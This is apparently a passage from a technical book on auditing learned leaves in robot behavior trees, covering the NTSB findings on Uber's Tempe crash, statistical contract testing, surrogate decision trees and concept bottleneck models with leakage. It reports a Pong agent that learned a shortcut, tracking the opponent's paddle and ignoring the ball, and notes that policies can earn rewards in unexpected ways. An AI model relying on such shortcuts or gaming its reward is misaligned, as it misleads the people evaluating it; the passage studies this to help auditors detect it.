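The written rules account for most of the predictions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions, which here would have shown that she was crossing the road. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the person's movement and only if it kept labeling the person as a pedestrian.

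Other rules governed emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where preventing a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the software was allowed to use. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, the software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. If braking within those limits could prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

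A reader could find a serious flaw in these rules without any log. The one-second wait began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. If the obstacle stayed in place and the car kept its speed, the car would be closer after the wait and need to brake even harder, so the software would never brake hard for that obstacle. The NTSB concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

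The rules were enough to establish some of the investigation's findings, but others required logged outputs or video:

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact | Logged outputs |
| It never labeled her as a pedestrian | Logged outputs |
| A change of label discarded an object's history | Decision rules |
| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | Decision rules |
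| Braking had to wait for one second in an emergency | Decision rules |
| That second began 1.2 seconds before impact | Logged outputs |
| The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds | Camera inside the car |

Before the Tempe crash, a safety reviewer with only the rules could have asked what would happen if an object's label kept changing. Investigators needed the logged labels to establish that the label had kept changing in the crash.

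The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the trouble lay in how the software labeled her and predicted her path. If the same rules had formed a behavior tree with a condition called CollisionAhead?, its trace would have shown that condition failing at every tick until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then succeeding. An investigator who saw only this trace might conclude that the sensors had picked her up too late and recommend better ones.

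The labels don't show why the classifier misidentified her, and the NTSB gives two different reasons. Where it describes the recorded data, it attributes the failure to her crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. In its later analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians and attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second reason fits the rules better, since they provided for people labeled as pedestrians outside a crosswalk. To settle the question, investigators would have had to study the classifier and its inputs from that night.

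Uber reran the case, but with newer software. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the investigation, lists the version in the car as 2018.071.3p1. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that it correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 meters away. The new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. It differed from the old version in several ways, so the test doesn't show which change improved the result, and the company under investigation ran the test itself.

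Investigators also depended on Uber for the original log. They built their timeline from a data summary and a playback that Uber supplied. They compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed. The NTSB describes no similar check for the labels.

Independent recordings also need checking. In the video from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, although the video alone might suggest that no driver could have avoided the woman.

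The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed inadequate safety management at Uber among the contributing factors. The operator had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction in the preceding 19 minutes. The inward-facing camera showed her looking toward the bottom of the center console, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Investigators could not have established that she was distracted from information about the car's decision rules or classifier.

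## Ways to make learned leaves open to inspection

After the Tempe crash, investigators could read Uber's decision rules but could not tell from them why the classifier had mislabeled the woman. An auditor of the parcel robot would face the same problem with PersonNear? and Grasp. Engineers can reduce the problem by testing each learned leaf against a written contract, splitting it into smaller leaves, using a readable model to imitate or replace it, or training it to work through named concepts. None of these methods makes a leaf fully open to inspection, and they help with different requirements.

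### Testing a leaf against its contract

A leaf's contract can't be tested if it consists only of a name such as "Grasp." In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (2026), a developer writes down each skill's parameters and the conditions under which it returns success, running or failure. An AI agent then combines the skills into a behavior tree, and a program rejects any tree that contains an unlisted skill or passes a skill the wrong type of parameter. This checks how the tree uses its leaves but not whether the leaves behave as their contracts specify. *CABTO* (2026) gives every action both a model of its intended effect and a policy that produces its actual effect. A contract test can run the policy many times and count how often the actual effect differs from the intended one.

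The calculation that gave about 3,000 test images for PersonNear? works for Grasp too. If Grasp breaks its contract with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* trials without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when *p* is exactly at the limit:

```
(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
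n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995
```

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the upper limit as 13.9% after 20 such trials and 5.8% after 50.

At one minute per grasp, 3,000 trials take 50 hours. If one of them fails, the engineer needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim. The leaf's failure rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A leaf that fails once in 2,000 trials on average has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. If workers approach the robot 200 times a day, PersonNear? would miss about one approach every five days at that rate.

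Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, tests each policy ten times per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a difference that takes 80 trials to establish from successes and failures alone can take only 18 with partial scores. But showing that a policy's failure rate is below a strict limit still takes thousands of trials.

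The trials must also be independent, and ten consecutive images of the same crouching worker are closer to one trial than to ten. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* adds that support for claims about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. If Grasp lifts 30 kinds of box 100 times each, the 3,000 successes show only that it can probably handle about 90% of the kinds it might encounter.

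PersonNear? needs separate limits for misses and false alarms, because a miss endangers someone while a false alarm only wastes time. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a driverless car's safety monitor that made two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions. They show that if a less detailed log recorded four failures without their types, an assessor trying to interpret it cautiously could still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

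All these calculations assume that future cases come from the same mixture as the tests. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit each claim to one set of operating conditions, such as a particular software version on dry city streets by day. Suppose PersonNear? misses half of all crouching people and nobody else, and 1 in 10,000 people in the test images is crouching. Its miss rate is 1 in 20,000, so it has an 86% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. If the company then installs the robot beside low shelves, where one person in ten is crouching, the same network's miss rate rises to 1 in 20.

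Retraining has a similar effect, because the old trials tested a different network. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats thoroughly retraining a component and moving to another country as changes in the failure rate. Earlier results may still justify some confidence in the new version, but they no longer support the original limit.

Failure limits for separate leaves also add up. The rule that the arm must be still near people relies on four leaves. If each has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the worst case for the rule is 4 in 1,000, at only 80% confidence. Showing a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole rule at 95% confidence would take about 17,500 clean trials per leaf, whereas testing the assembled robot would take only 3,000 clean, independent approaches. Separate tests are still useful for finding the faulty leaf, and an engineer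 who retrains Grasp can see which contract to test again.

#### When sampling is unnecessary

If a network has few possible inputs, engineers can test every one instead of sampling. Serbinowska and colleagues used BehaVerify on a simulated drone that flies around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. A network takes the coordinates of the drone and its goal and either picks a direction or keeps the drone still. Each of the four coordinates has ten values, so BehaVerify could run the network on all 10,000 combinations and put the outputs in a table. It then checked the tree, the table and the drone's surroundings together.

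BehaVerify checked two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. It proved that neither would ever steer the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the drone would always reach its goal with the first network but could stop partway and stay there forever with the second. One wrong answer can be enough to cause this, because if the drone doesn't move, the network gets the same input again. No comparable table could cover every image that PersonNear? might receive from a camera.

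Another option is to build the tree so that less depends on the learned leaf. Sprague and Ögren proved in 2018 that this arrangement can guarantee safety and progress even with an unreliable learned controller:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── SafetyOK?
│   └── EmergencyController
├── Fallback
│   ├── TimeOK?
│   └── HandWrittenController
└── LearnedController
```

The learned controller runs only while the situation is safe and time remains. The proof holds whatever the network has learned, provided the emergency controller takes over early enough that no single step by another controller can reach the danger zone. The hand-written controller must also be able to reach the goal from wherever the emergency controller leaves the system.

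The parcel robot could use a laser scanner for SafetyOK?, with enough margin to allow for the speed of an approaching worker. The rule about people would no longer rely on PersonNear?. The auditor would still have to test the scanner and the brakes, but would not have to work out what the classifier had learned.

A contract test covers only what the contract mentions. Testers can check the 40-newton limit on Grasp once the contract includes it and the gripper has a force sensor. They can't tell whether PersonNear? responds to people or to their vests unless the test images include people without vests and vests without people.

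### Splitting a leaf into smaller ones

If engineers split Grasp into Approach, CloseGripper and Lift, the trace shows how far a failed grasp got, and they can put a check between any two steps. They can also write some of the new leaves by hand. Approach may need a trained policy to handle oddly placed boxes, but CloseGripper could be a few lines of code that close the fingers until the force sensor reads a set value below 40 newtons. An auditor could then check the force limit in the code, but would still have to test the sensor and make sure Lift does not tighten the grip.

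Even if every new leaf is a network, each has a narrower task. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) uses behavior trees with small networks at some leaves, such as one that moves a character to a given place while avoiding obstacles. Each network trains on a focused reward, often for a single quantity. This makes it easier to state the leaf's purpose, and so to write its contract, but a policy can still earn its reward in an unexpected way.

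Splitting can also make the robot worse at its job. A single policy can approach a box at an angle that suits the later lift, whereas a separate Approach leaf may stop wherever its contract allows. If each of three leaves succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole grasp succeeds only 91% of the time. No published experiment seems to have split one learned leaf and measured the change in performance, so it is hard to say how large the drop usually is.

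The larger diagram is mainly a problem for people. Two extra actions add about 14 nodes and edges by Iovino and colleagues' rough formula, and most practitioners already find it hard to decide how much detail a tree should show. Size is less of a problem for automated checking. When Serbinowska and colleagues enlarged a test tree from 11 nodes to 2,055, the time to check one kind of property rose from 0.01 to 2.2 seconds, and the time to check another kind rose from 0.01 seconds to about two and a half minutes.

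Engineers can get some of the same detail without changing the policy. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tree to specify what a policy should do. A program matches each part of a recorded run to a part of the tree and scores how well the policy did there. Over many runs, the scores show how competent the policy is at each leaf. A specification for Grasp could require the robot to approach, close its gripper with less than 40 newtons of force and then lift. If the recording includes force readings, the scores would distinguish the gentle policy from the one that crushes boxes, even though both return the same statuses.

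This works only for steps and quantities that someone has thought to specify. It also shows what the policy did in those runs but not why, so neither a specification like this nor a finer tree can show what a network such as PersonNear? responds to.

### Imitating the policy with a readable tree

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate a learned one. For a policy, it is often a decision tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard procedure called DAgger to produce one:

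1. Run the trained policy and record each situation along with the action the policy chose.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the situation.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and ask the original policy what it would have done in the situations that arise.
4. Add these answers to the data and fit the tree again, as often as necessary.

Without the third step, the tree would learn only from situations that the original policy gets into. A small mistake could then take the tree into an unfamiliar situation, where it would make more mistakes. VIPER, a well-known variant from 2018, also focuses training on situations where a wrong choice would make the outcome much worse, using the original policy's estimates of how good each action is.

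An engineer can then turn the decision tree into a behavior tree. The question "Is the force below 30 newtons? If so, keep closing; otherwise, hold" becomes:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── ForceBelow30?
│   └── KeepClosing
└── Hold
```

This is equivalent as long as KeepClosing never returns failure.

#### What fidelity measures

Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of recorded situations in which it picks the same action as the original. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports surrogates of policies that coordinate groups of five to seven simulated drones. Fidelity was only 78.2% with the drones' raw observations as inputs, but 50 features that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it to 97.9%.

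A program then checked 18 properties of the trees, and 16 held. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. This result was about the trees, so a further test ran the original networks in simulation, and the results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. That test connects the proof to the real policies, but it is statistical and has the usual limits. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 decision nodes, so a computer could check it but a person could hardly read it.

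High fidelity can be uninformative. In the earlier example, PersonNear? returned "no person" in 9,510 of 10,000 ticks, so a surrogate that always returns "no person" matches it on 95.1% of ticks. An auditor of this surrogate would conclude that the robot never stops for people, although the real robot stopped for most of them. Fidelity reports should therefore give separate figures for the situations that matter, such as the ticks in which someone was near.

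Now suppose a more sensible surrogate for the whole robot is 95% faithful, and an auditor proves that it never chooses to move the arm near a person. The original can break the rule only where the two disagree, so:

```
P(original breaks rule) ≤ P(surrogate breaks rule) + P(they disagree)
                        = 0 + 0.05
```

This allows up to 500 violations in 10,000 ticks. People were near in only 500 ticks, so the proof does not rule out a robot that never stops for anyone. The limit also applies only to situations like those in which the researchers measured fidelity. For a requirement about a sequence of actions, such as reaching a goal, disagreements accumulate. If they are independent, a run of 20 decisions has only a 36% chance of containing none. Serbinowska and colleagues' drone got stuck even though its network was wrong far less than 5% of the time.

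Surrogates can also give wrong explanations. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, by Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, describes a decision tree of at most 15 leaves trained to imitate a robot boat's decisions. The tree predicted the boat's behavior with about 90% accuracy in simulation and 99% in a river trial, where one of the six behaviors did not occur. In one simulated case, its explanation was false because it relied on a progress variable that did not show that a survey had already started. The researchers suspect that their data lacked one of the boat's internal variables, in which case more training on the same variables might not have fixed the error.

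Even a correct prediction by the surrogate doesn't show that the original reached its decision the same way. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) says only that a path through the surrogate gives rules the agent "may" have used.

#### Using the readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and a user may not know which. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features.

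For a robot, this means letting the decision tree choose the actions. The tree is then the controller, so the 5% disagreement no longer weakens the audit. The disagreement might still make the robot perform better or worse, which engineers can measure. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree for the video game RoadRunner agreed with the original policy only 54.7% of the time but outscored it. A different readable model, for Ms. Pac-Man, agreed with its original policy 82.9% of the time but played badly.

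A tree that will replace the network may not need to imitate it. *SPOT* (2025) points out that the best readable policy may behave differently from the best black box. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained trees directly on the task and found their method competitive with imitation.

One reply to Rudin is that a readable type of model can still be unreadable in practice. Lipton had already argued in 2016 that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network, and the drones' trees with 1,800 nodes are a good example. But *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) warns that small trees can perform poorly when they imitate a complex policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of a tree step by step and measures the effect on performance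 each time.

Another reply is that many leaves have no meaningful features to start from. A tree that tested individual pixels would be readable only in a trivial sense, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that VIPER does not scale well beyond low-dimensional inputs. Rudin's advice therefore suits a leaf that uses the battery level and the remaining work to decide when to recharge. Grasp and PersonNear? first need a component that turns camera images into features a tree can use.

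### Making a leaf use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model does this in two stages. One network turns an image into scores for concepts that people have named, and another model makes the decision from those scores:

```
image → concept scores → decision
```

For PersonNear?, the concepts could be "person visible" and "distance to the person," with a written rule that applies a two-meter limit. As with the robot in *ConceptTree*, engineers could then trace a mistake to one concept, either a missed worker or a misjudged distance, and correct it there.

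#### The wrong strategy in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and picks an action with a decision tree extracted by VIPER. With some human guidance about which concepts and rewards to use, the agents performed about as well as ordinary deep networks, or better.

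In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that one agent chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball had a correlation above 99%.

To test this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of the ordinary networks. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles for those networks, so a viewer could easily have thought that the networks were playing sensibly. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it played well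 whether the opponent was visible or not.

This is good evidence that a readable policy can help people find a fault that scores and importance maps don't reveal. Reading the tree suggested what was wrong, and the experiment with the invisible opponent confirmed it. However, the agents got almost perfect object positions from the game's memory, so they did not have to recognize anything in an image. In tests with simulated detection errors, versions with neural networks in place of the decision trees still learned about as well in every game but one. In a warehouse, detecting the objects is the hard part, and that is what PersonNear? is for.

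An agent that receives named objects as input can still learn a bad strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that agents with object-based inputs coped better with changes in a game's appearance but still relied on shortcuts that failed when the game's rules changed.

#### Information that the names don't declare

In 2021, two research groups showed that concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. For example, the "person visible" score might be 0.91 for people in vests and 0.84 for people without them. Both values mean "yes," so a log of the concepts would look normal, but the second stage can use the difference to treat people with and without vests differently.

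Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the correct decision. Task leakage occurs when

```
I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)
```

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage usually doesn't make a model less accurate, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that it can be hard to detect.

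*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a model that still makes accurate decisions must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an older type of model leaked strongly.

A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one, ECBM, scored almost zero because it makes its decision from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts carry no hidden information, but they don't explain the decision either.

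Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because a list of concepts is rarely complete. He compared two models that identify bird species from images using 22 named concepts. The first used only these concepts and was right 47.6% of the time. The second also used 500 unnamed values and was right 73.3% of the time. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and for each species they shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important concepts. When the second model was suitably trained, people could still improve its answers by correcting its concept predictions.

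Whether this matters to an auditor depends on the requirement. If PersonNear? must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, the leaky model may well be the safer choice, and contract tests can check its miss rate. If the leaf must not treat people differently because of their clothing, 500 unnamed values are a serious problem, since any of them could carry information about clothing. An auditor could not conclude from a correct list of concepts that the model had ignored everything else.

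An engineer can limit leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no before the second stage uses it, although this may reduce accuracy. A condition in a behavior tree already does this, because it returns only success or failure. If the engineer replaced PersonNear? with two conditions, PersonVisible? and WithinTwoMeters?, the rest of the tree would receive only a yes or no from each, as long as neither wrote anything to the blackboard.

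But PersonVisible? would still be a network, and it might have learned to detect vests. One of the 2021 studies found that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image. PersonVisible? would therefore need the same contract tests as PersonNear?.
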